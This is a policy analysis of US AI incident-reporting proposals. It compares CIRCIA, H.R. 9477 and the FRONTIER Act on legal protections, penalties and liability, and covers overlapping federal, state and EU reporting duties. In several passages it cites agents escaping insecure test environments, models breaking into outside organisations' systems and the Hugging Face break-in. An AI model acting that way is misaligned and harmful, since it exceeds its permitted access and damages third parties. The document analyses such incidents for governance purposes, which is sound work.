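The protections change once CISA issues a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code, an answer to the initial request gets the same protection as an ordinary report. But if an answer to a subpoena suggests grounds for a prosecution or regulatory action, the director may pass the information to the Attorney General or a federal regulator, who may use it against the company. The act also does not expressly extend its other protections to subpoenaed information. A company that receives a request therefore has a strong reason to answer it before CISA issues a subpoena.

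A company has much less reason to report before CISA asks than to answer once it does. If it says nothing for six months and then answers a request within 72 hours, its information gets the same protection as that of a company that reported on time. If it expects CISA never to find out, staying silent may look safer. The FBI's access to Hive's victim list showed how many attacks can stay hidden from the authorities.

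### Which protections the AI bills copy

H.R. 9477 copies most of CIRCIA's protections, while the July FRONTIER Act provides little protection beyond confidentiality. The table's last column covers the section of the July text that creates the reporting duty.

| Protection or penalty | CIRCIA | H.R. 9477 | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt | Confidential submission, but no express exemption |
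| Use as evidence | Not allowed in any proceeding | Not allowed in proceedings against the developer that reported | No restriction |
| Regulatory action against the reporter | Not allowed, with exceptions | Not allowed, with exceptions | No restriction |
| Legal privilege | Survives reporting | Survives reporting | No provision |
| Lawsuits over the act of reporting | Not allowed | No provision | No provision |
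| Voluntary reports | Same protections | No provision | No provision |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | No fine; contempt for defying a court | $2 million for each day | $1 million for each day |

The limit on evidence in H.R. 9477, a U.S. House bill, applies only to proceedings against the developer that filed the report. Suppose an outside testing company leaves a test environment connected to the internet, and a lab's agent escapes and damages a business. If the business's owner sued the testing company, the bill would not stop the owner from seeking the lab's report. A lab that depended on the testing company might therefore describe the company's mistake vaguely.

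H.R. 9477 also does not clearly remove any protection when the Secretary of Commerce has to subpoena information. A developer that resisted could face penalties but still argue that regulators may not use the information against it. CIRCIA's approach would work better because it gives a developer another reason to cooperate before the Secretary issues a subpoena.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act on Representative Trahan's website, a developer could give evidence against itself by reporting an incident honestly. Large frontier developers must follow their own published safety frameworks and face penalties if they don't. For example, a framework might promise a weekly review of test records, and the developer might admit after an incident that nobody had reviewed them for 60 days. A state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports could read that admission and sue for up to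 $60 million. The developer could reduce that risk by reporting little more than the date and type of incident, because the July text requires so few details.

The same text prohibits knowingly false statements in the public reports that developers must issue with new models, but not in incident reports. Federal law separately makes it a crime to lie to a government agency, so a developer could not safely invent a harmless cause for an incident, though it would have more room to leave things out.

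Representative Trahan's November revision may have added protections. Hashim and colleagues mention none in their 4 December comparison of the revision with the other main bills, but a short comparison could easily leave out a clause on evidence. They say the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that liability did not depend on negligence, admitting that a safeguard had failed would add less to a developer's legal risk, though a report could still help the victim prove whose model caused the harm.

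### How penalties affect the decision to report

If both bills had been in force and had covered the false tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic could have faced up to $4 million under H.R. 9477 for being two days late, and up to $6 million under the July FRONTIER Act for being six days late. Large labs could afford either penalty, but one that grows every day gives them a good reason to file a late report quickly.

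A daily penalty can also discourage a developer that is already very late from reporting. Suppose a lab realises that it should have reported an incident 30 days ago. Under H.R. 9477, coming forward now could cost it up to $60 million. If it stays silent and Commerce finds out a year later, the maximum rises to $790 million. A lab that cared only about penalties, and expected the maximum each time, would stay silent if it thought the chance of discovery was below about 8%. Doubling the daily penalty would double both maximums and leave the 8% threshold unchanged.

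Developers would have more reason to report incidents if hidden ones were more likely to be discovered. The July FRONTIER Act's confidential channel is open to the public, so employees could use it to tip off the government. Congress could also limit the penalty for developers that come forward before anyone asks. H.R. 9477 already directs the Secretary to consider good-faith efforts to comply, but lawyers advising worried developers would prefer a fixed limit.

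Heavy penalties can also produce too many reports. If misjudging a borderline event could cost $2 million a day, a cautious lab may report every such event. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that overly broad reporting duties could discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings. It thinks voluntary channels are generally better suited to less serious events.

H.R. 9477 could also undermine such channels because its protections cover information submitted under the bill, so a lab that voluntarily reported an event too minor for the bill might not be protected. CIRCIA protects voluntary reports of cyber incidents as well as required ones. An AI law should do the same for voluntary reports of control incidents, since the agencies that issued the October guidance cannot change the rules of evidence by publishing advice.

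### When the developer caused the harm

CIRCIA's protections are fairly easy to defend when they cover a hospital that criminals have attacked, but an AI developer may have caused the harm it is reporting. Suppose its agent breaks into a small software company after engineers had warned that the test environment was insecure. The developer admits this in its report, but the software company's owners never see the admission. A law meant to prevent accidents would then help a negligent company defend itself against the people it had harmed.

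CIRCIA does not completely avoid this problem, since a hospital that is the victim of a cyberattack may also have harmed its patients by neglecting its security. Congress accepted protecting the hospital's report as long as the patients could prove their case with other evidence.

H.R. 9477 includes the same safeguard. It preserves liability based on information "obtained independently of the report", so the software company could still demand the engineers' emails in court.

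#### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, reports that state officials had said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. California could therefore sue over an incident that its own law had not required OpenAI to report.

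If OpenAI had instead filed a protected report under H.R. 9477, California could not have used the report, but it could have drawn on OpenAI's public statements, METR's investigation and Hugging Face's records. It could also have demanded OpenAI's internal documents during the lawsuit. The most important documents for the claim that the attack was foreseeable would be those from before July, such as risk assessments and warnings from staff. None of these would have been written solely for a report on an attack that had not yet happened.

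The bill could still have complicated enforcement for California. It bars state governments from using submitted information to bring an enforcement action, so OpenAI might have argued that the state had learned a particular fact from the report. California would then have had to show that it had another source. CIRCIA's rule that records created for other purposes remain open to discovery would make such arguments harder. An AI law could add that the logs and emails remain available however the other side first heard of the incident.

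The suit is only a few weeks old, so it does not show that California can win without a report. The Hugging Face case was also unusually easy to investigate, because the victim was a technology company and OpenAI agreed to outside scrutiny. GovAI notes that the investigations were voluntary and limited, and left important questions unanswered. OpenAI might have published less if a confidential report had satisfied its legal duty.

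Independent proof is much harder to find when the victims do not know about the incident. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach after its models broke into their systems had not noticed the intrusions. If a developer in that position told only Commerce, the victims would have no reason to look for evidence. H.R. 9477 does not require developers to notify victims. Congress could make the protections conditional on the developer notifying every victim it can identify, as Anthropic tried to do.

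Protecting individual reports could even make later negligence easier to prove. Hoefer hopes that incident records will help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. Courts could not use the protected reports, but they could consider warnings the agency had published. If the agency had warned that AI agents may turn to a live website when a practice copy fails, another developer whose agent did the same could not easily claim that the failure was unforeseeable.

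### Limited immunity in aviation

CIRCIA's protections are worth little to a company whose incident is bound to become public, because others can prove the facts without its report. US aviation offers more valuable protection. If a pilot accidentally flies into restricted airspace and reports it to NASA within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, even if an air traffic controller saw it happen. The FAA may still record a violation.

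This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and pilots cannot use it if the FAA has found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Within those limits, pilots gain most from reporting when someone else may already know about the violation, whereas a company in a similar position gains much less under CIRCIA.

The NASA system is voluntary, but a compulsory system can also protect people who report mistakes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents involving AI agents, points to the European Union's aviation rules, which combine compulsory and voluntary reporting and remove identifying details. Under their "just culture" principle, aviation workers are not punished for honest mistakes but remain accountable for gross negligence and deliberate violations. The paper suggests a similar approach for the reports that AI providers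 must file under the EU AI Act.

The paper also recommends that standardised reports protect privacy by using broad categories instead of narrative text. Those categories would be enough for statistics, but an agency could not use them to explain why an AI agent had escaped. The paper acknowledges this trade-off and suggests different levels of detail for publication, for reproducing an incident and for use in court. A developer could therefore give the receiving agency a full account while the public saw only the categories.

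Aviation's immunity would need changes for AI. It protects individuals, who may go years without breaking a rule, whereas a lab runs thousands of tests and could easily have several incidents in a year. Under a five-year limit, most labs would lose immunity after their first mistake. Congress could instead refuse immunity when the same fault recurs, which would also give developers a reason to fix it.

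Protection could sensibly start with incidents that harmed nobody outside the company. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering liability protections or regulatory "good faith" credits to companies that disclose near misses. Protecting these reports would not weaken any victim's claim, because there are no victims. If an incident seriously harmed someone, the developer's report could still be protected, but the developer would have to pay any damages or penalties that others could establish without using the report.

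### What GovAI recommends

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, also wants governments to encourage early and candid reports. It recommends that they try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions. A trial makes sense because nobody yet knows how much more AI developers would disclose in return. The brief also recommends that governments:

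- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to establish which agent was responsible for an action;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

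Several of these measures would help prevent a safe harbour from protecting negligence. A victim can prove a case without the developer's report only if the logs survive and someone can trace the agent to its developer. An independent investigator could gather that evidence while it was fresh. Current laws do not guarantee an independent investigation even when governments learn of an incident. For example, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, but EU rules did not require one or oblige developers to share lessons routinely.

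Congress would also have to decide whether victims could use the investigator's findings in court. People suing for damages after a plane crash may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. An AI investigator could similarly publish a timeline of what an agent did and which safeguards were on, and leave the court to decide whether the developer had been careless.

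## Avoiding duplicate reports to several governments

An American company may already have to report a single cyberattack to several federal agencies, and CIRCIA would add CISA to the list. A frontier developer whose model weights were stolen might have to report to two federal agencies, two states, the European Union and its own investors.

### Dozens of duties with different clocks

Congress knew about the overlap when it passed CIRCIA, which set up a council of federal agencies to study it. The Department of Homeland Security published the council's findings in September 2023. The council counted 45 federal reporting requirements already in force at 22 agencies and seven more that agencies were proposing or amending (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023, *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes*).

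The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published a newer count in *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026). It lists 117 federal cybersecurity regulations, of which 48, issued by 27 agencies, require private companies to report incidents. Fifteen of the 48 apply to financial services. GAO found the regulations partly by keyword search and counted them differently from the council, so the higher figure isn't proof that the number has grown, but it is also no evidence that three years of harmonization work have reduced it.

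Deadlines vary widely. In 2023 the Department of Energy required some reports within an hour, while the Transportation Security Administration allowed 24 hours, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The rules for listed companies, banks and health care differ in more than their deadlines.

| Who reports | Who receives the report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | Investors, through a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Incidents that are material, meaning important to investors | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material |
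| Banks | The bank's main federal regulator | Incidents that seriously disrupt the bank's services, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank determines that such an incident has occurred |
| Health providers and insurers | Patients and the Department of Health and Human Services | Breaches of unsecured health information | 60 days after discovery; for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people, the department can wait until after the end of the year |

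Suppose ransomware hits a listed company that runs hospitals. The company has 60 days from discovering the breach to tell patients, but four business days to tell investors once its managers decide that the attack is material. That decision may come a week or two after the discovery, so the company's lawyers have to track when each period starts as well as when it ends.

Some of these differences make sense. Investors want to know whether an attack will affect the company's profits, and patients want to know whether anyone has their records. CISA would first want a copy of the malicious software, which is of little use to either group. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that harmonization will keep failing until governments identify the decisions each report should inform, because those decisions should determine the deadline and the questions.

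Other differences serve no obvious purpose. Healey quotes the council's finding that federal agencies used 13 forms and 10 websites for incident reports, and that only three of the 22 agencies accepted another agency's form.

The council recommended one model definition of a reportable incident and a standard deadline of 72 hours after an organization reasonably believes one has occurred, with exceptions where an agency needed reports sooner or could wait longer. It also proposed a common form that agencies could add their own questions to. Because some definitions and deadlines are set by statute, it asked Congress to let agencies adopt its recommendations despite those laws. It also asked for authority to collect and share a common set of facts, and for an exemption from public-records requests.

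By July 2026, GAO judged that the executive branch had made limited progress. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) describes one example of progress, a pending rule that would require many federal contractors to report breaches of sensitive government information within 72 hours. An earlier draft allowed eight hours, but the drafters chose 72 to match CIRCIA's deadline. The Chamber of Commerce complained that contractors would still have to report to a separate contact at each agency. A contractor that is also a covered entity could therefore have to send two reports to two places by the same deadline.

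### CIRCIA's exception for reports to other agencies

CIRCIA does not repeal any older requirement. It instead excuses a company from reporting to CISA if a report to another federal agency will do the same job. Three conditions apply:

1. The company must have a legal duty, which can come from a contract, to give the other agency substantially similar information.
2. That report must be due within a substantially similar time.
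3. CISA and the other agency must have an agreement and a way of sharing the reports.

The proposed rule calls the third item a "CIRCIA Agreement". CISA would list the agreements on its website after issuing the final rule, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. An agreement could expire or either side could end it (CISA, *CIRCIA Draft Regulations*, 2024), so a company under attack would have to check that the agreement it was relying on was still in force. The company would still have to preserve the same data and records as one that reported to CISA (CISA, 2024).

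None of the three rules in the table clearly qualifies for the exception, even though it looks generous. Banks report quickly enough, but they only have to send a simple notice, which contains much less than CISA wants. Sixty days is far too long for CISA, and four business days is too long even if a company decides on the first day that an incident is material.

Another agency's deadline might not be close enough to CISA's even if the two are identical. Under the proposed rule, the other agency must receive the report early enough to pass it on before CISA's deadline. Credit unions have 72 hours to report to their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration. If a credit union reports after 71 hours, the regulator has one hour to forward the report to CISA.

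Credit unions doubted that they could use the exception. NAFCU, their trade group, pointed out in *Regulatory Comment CISA Cyber Incident Reporting* that CISA wanted more forensic detail and more follow-up reports than their regulator did. The regulator could ask for more, but then every credit union, including any that CIRCIA does not cover, would have to answer CISA's questions.

CISA would also have to negotiate separately with each agency, and some agencies would first have to change their own rules. Covering every agency the council counted could take around twenty agreements. An agency satisfied with the reports it already receives has little reason to do this work, because the benefit goes to CISA and the companies. An agreement with the Transportation Security Administration would be easier to reach than most, since its directives already require some companies to report to CISA.

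The agreements are slow to arrange, but without them a company could report an attack to its own regulator and CISA might never hear about it. Congress passed CIRCIA to solve this problem.

### What industry representatives told GAO

GAO held four panel discussions with industry representatives between May 2025 and July 2026. Twelve people attended the first two, seven the third, and six the last. Participants in the earlier panels said that incident reporting was often duplicative and that reporting to several agencies took time away from responding to attacks. At one panel, industry leaders urged the administration to give the Office of the National Cyber Director a clear mandate to resolve differences between agencies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

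*CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), an account of the last panel by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, gives the clearest example. Participants from financial services described reporting one incident to the National Credit Union Administration within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed rule, and to investors within four business days. Each rule defined an incident differently. Participants from two trade associations for power companies named eight federal regulations that they considered duplicative or conflicting.

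The twenty-five people on GAO's panels are too few to represent sixteen sectors, and GAO chose the last six from organisations that had already filed comments on the rules. When GAO attributed a view to "a few" of them, it meant one or two. Readers can check the complaint about different deadlines against the regulations, but the panels are weaker evidence of how much the duplication costs.

GAO published the last panel's views on 28 September 2026. The next day, Federal News Network reported National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's assurance that the final CIRCIA rule would fit existing requirements. GAO had asked his office about its harmonization plans in September 2025 and June 2026 but had received no answers by the end of June. The final rule could use more familiar definitions or include fewer questions, but wording alone can't fulfil Cairncross's assurance, because the exception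 helps nobody until other agencies sign agreements.

### One theft of model weights

A theft of model weights could create the same overlap in AI. Suppose that by March 2028 the CIRCIA rule is in force as CISA proposed it, and Congress has passed the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act without its section on state law. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March, security staff at an American lab conclude that intruders have copied the weights of its best model. The lab is publicly traded and has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. On Wednesday its managers decide that the theft is material to investors.

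| Recipient | Is the theft reportable? | Clock | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Yes, as a substantial loss of confidentiality | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March |
| Commerce | Yes, always | 72 hours from learning enough facts for a reasonable belief | 9 a.m., Thursday 9 March |
| EU AI Office | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | 5 days from awareness | Saturday 11 March |
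| Investors | Yes, because it is material | Four business days from that decision | Tuesday 14 March |
| New York | Only if it results in death or injury | 72 hours | None yet |
| California | Only if it results in death or injury | 15 days from discovery | None yet |

The lab owes four first reports in eight days, but none to New York or California, the two states in the table, although both have AI incident reporting laws. Suppose the lab learns on 6 September that extortionists used the stolen model to shut down a hospital and a patient died. If the death counts as a result of the theft, the lab must report to New York by 9 September and to California by 21 September. These would be its first reports to either state, six months after the theft.

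The table leaves out some possible reports. Illinois also has a frontier AI law. If the intruders took customers' personal information, data breach laws in all fifty states might apply. H.R. 9477 would give the lab seven days to report to Commerce instead of three.

CIRCIA's exception might let the lab report only to Commerce instead of to both Commerce and CISA. The deadlines match, but the July FRONTIER Act requires far less detail than CISA would. Commerce could require the same detail by regulation, copying CISA's questions for thefts of model weights. The two agencies would then need an agreement, and the lab would probably have to report to Commerce well before the 72nd hour. Congress could avoid these steps by stating in the AI law that a report to either agency counts for both and requiring the agencies to share it immediately.

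The exception could not remove any of the other reports. It does not apply to state or foreign governments, and a confidential report to an agency cannot inform investors. The SEC's rule does let a company delay its filing if the Attorney General finds that publication would seriously endanger national security or public safety, and the lab might well ask for that delay.

#### How much the duplication matters

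Paperwork is a smaller burden for a frontier developer than for a credit union, because the developer has plenty of lawyers and should rarely have its model weights stolen. Duplicate reporting could still do harm in the first three days, when the few engineers who understand the intrusion must both stop it and answer questions from several governments. If the developer tells CISA on Thursday that the intruders copied one model and tells the EU on Saturday that they copied two, a plaintiff may later present an honest correction as a contradiction. Every extra copy of the report also gives thieves another place to steal a description of the developer's defences from.

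The deadlines in the table differ, but a single confidential notice sent on Thursday morning would meet all the deadlines for notifying governments, provided that each government accepted the same notice. Different definitions are harder to reconcile, because the lab has to analyse the event separately under each law before it knows whether it must report at all.

### Overriding state reporting laws

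Congress could eliminate the state reports by overriding the laws that require them. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan argued for more uniformity when they released their June 2026 draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes an article in which they pointed out that developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. The case for an override will get stronger if more states pass reporting laws. A developer can cope with three state definitions of an incident, but twenty would create much more legal work and give the public little more information.

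For three years, the June draft would have overridden state rules on developing AI models. DLA Piper thought these rules could include the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The federal reporting duty would also have lapsed after three years, so states could have resumed their own reporting requirements if Congress did not renew the law.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act on Representative Trahan's website has no such time limit. Its section 9 prevents states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on developers to report safety or security incidents to a government. California might argue that SB 53's reporting duty is not "new" because it predates the act. The rest of the section suggests that the drafters wanted to override such laws, but the two sides could still dispute the meaning of "new" in court.

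The bigger problem is that Section 9 could take effect months before the general duty to report to Commerce. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would apply from the day the President signed the act. The general duty might not apply until the federal reporting mechanism, due 180 days later, is in place. If the President signed the act on 15 January 2027, developers might have no general duty to report AI incidents to any American government until mid-July. If the mechanism were as late as the CIRCIA rule, the gap would last more than 19 months. The act's 24-hour duty to tell law enforcement about imminent danger to life would still apply, as would CIRCIA once its rule was in force.

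If Congress overrode state reporting duties before Commerce was receiving reports, states would lose few reports in the meantime, because their laws mostly require them only after someone is killed or hurt. But those are the reports states would most want. Congress could prevent this gap by overriding a state duty only after Commerce certified that it was receiving reports, and by restoring the duty if the federal system stopped working.

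Even with no gap, states would lose a second chance to learn about an incident that Commerce had missed or chosen not to act on. But Section 9 preserves laws that do not single out AI developers, so a state could still sue a lab for negligence or require it to notify residents whose data was stolen.

Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December that none of the three main federal proposals, including the revised FRONTIER Act, would now override stronger state laws. It could be hard to tell which laws are stronger, though. SB 53's reporting duty looks weaker than the July FRONTIER Act's because it gives developers 15 days to report instead of three and covers fewer thefts. But a state law with a broader definition and a longer deadline would be stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Congress would do better to compare each duty separately or name the laws it means to override.

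### Accepting a federal report as compliance

California's SB 53 already includes a less drastic remedy. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is intended to address catastrophic risk and has incident reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated federal standard, and does so, also complies with California's reporting duty.

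The July FRONTIER Act would probably qualify as a substitute, because it covers the same four kinds of event, drops the injury requirement for two of them and sets a shorter deadline. H.R. 9477 is less certain to qualify, because it covers many more warning signs but has no separate clause for harm that has already happened. CIRCIA would be a poor substitute, since it covers only cyber incidents.

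This approach avoids the gap an override could create, because the state duty continues until an equivalent federal one exists. California also keeps some power over developers that choose the federal route, because a developer that fails to meet the federal standard also breaks California law, and the attorney general can sue.

But the federal standard does not have to provide for any report to California, so the state could punish a lab for missing a federal deadline but have no way of knowing that the lab had missed it. CIRCIA's exception requires an agreement to share reports, which protects CISA's access to them but makes the exception hard to use. SB 53's exception is easier to use because it requires no agreement, but California may not get the reports.

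The Office of Emergency Services also doesn't have to designate anything, and it would have to adopt a regulation first. New York and Illinois would make their own decisions, so a developer's federal report could satisfy one state but not another. Congress could help by defining reportable incidents at least as broadly as the states do and by promising the states copies of the reports.

### A shared form and portal

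The federal council's proposal for a common form would leave every law in place but let a company describe an incident only once. An AI version might begin with what happened, when the developer discovered it, which model it involved and who might be in danger. CISA could add questions about the intruders' methods, and Commerce about the model's behaviour. A portal would send the answers to each government the developer selected.

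Power companies, for example, can submit the incident reports required by grid reliability standards on a Department of Energy form they already use for other reports, according to Ampyx Cyber. But the two sets of reporting rules still have different thresholds, so a company has to decide separately whether each applies.

In AI too, a shared form could reduce the writing, but labs would still have to decide whether an agent's behaviour amounts to "loss of control". Agencies may also lack the legal authority to collect some of the answers, which is why the Cyber Incident Reporting Council asked Congress for help. A portal that held every lab's account of its weaknesses would also be an obvious target for hackers. In 2024, intruders broke into CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which collected security information from chemical plants.

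Agreeing on a common form should be easier for AI than for cybersecurity. The federal government tried to combine its cyber forms after agencies had spent years building their own systems. Only a few governments receive AI incident reports so far, and a few developers would file most of them. Commerce and the states could agree on a form in a few meetings, and doing so would be much cheaper before each has trained staff and built software around a different one.

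### Forwarding reports to the states

Congress could also have the developer report once to a federal agency, which would then send the report to the states. California would keep its access to the information, and the developer would not have to report to the state separately. The July FRONTIER Act comes close to this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports.

The act's wording makes state attorneys general's access to reports uncertain. They may opt in "pursuant to" regulations, but the act only says that the Under Secretary may issue those regulations and sets no deadline. An Under Secretary who did not want to share reports with the states could decline to issue them. By then, the states might already have lost the power to require reports under section 9. Even if the system worked, California's reports would go to its attorney general instead of the Office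 of Emergency Services.

Developers have good reason to dislike automatic forwarding. If every state opted in, a description of how thieves copied a model's weights could reach fifty more offices, each with its own security and subject to its own state's public-records law. Because the attorneys general could also sue over what they read, developers would probably include less in their reports.

Two limits would address much of that objection. The federal agency could send states a short notice within 24 hours, the deadline CIRCIA sets for CISA to share reports with other federal agencies, and give the full report only to officials who need it. States would also have to follow the limits on using the report against the developer, as they would under H.R. 9477.

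Forwarding works best together with California's approach. If Commerce sent a notice to every state with a reporting law, those states could accept the federal report as compliance and still learn about incidents. They would have to trust Commerce to forward the notices, so the state duty should apply again if Commerce stopped. If CISA accepted the same federal report, the lab in the example would eventually write three first reports instead of six: one for American governments, one for the EU and one for investors. Congress cannot waive the EU's report, but the lab could reuse most of the federal report for it.
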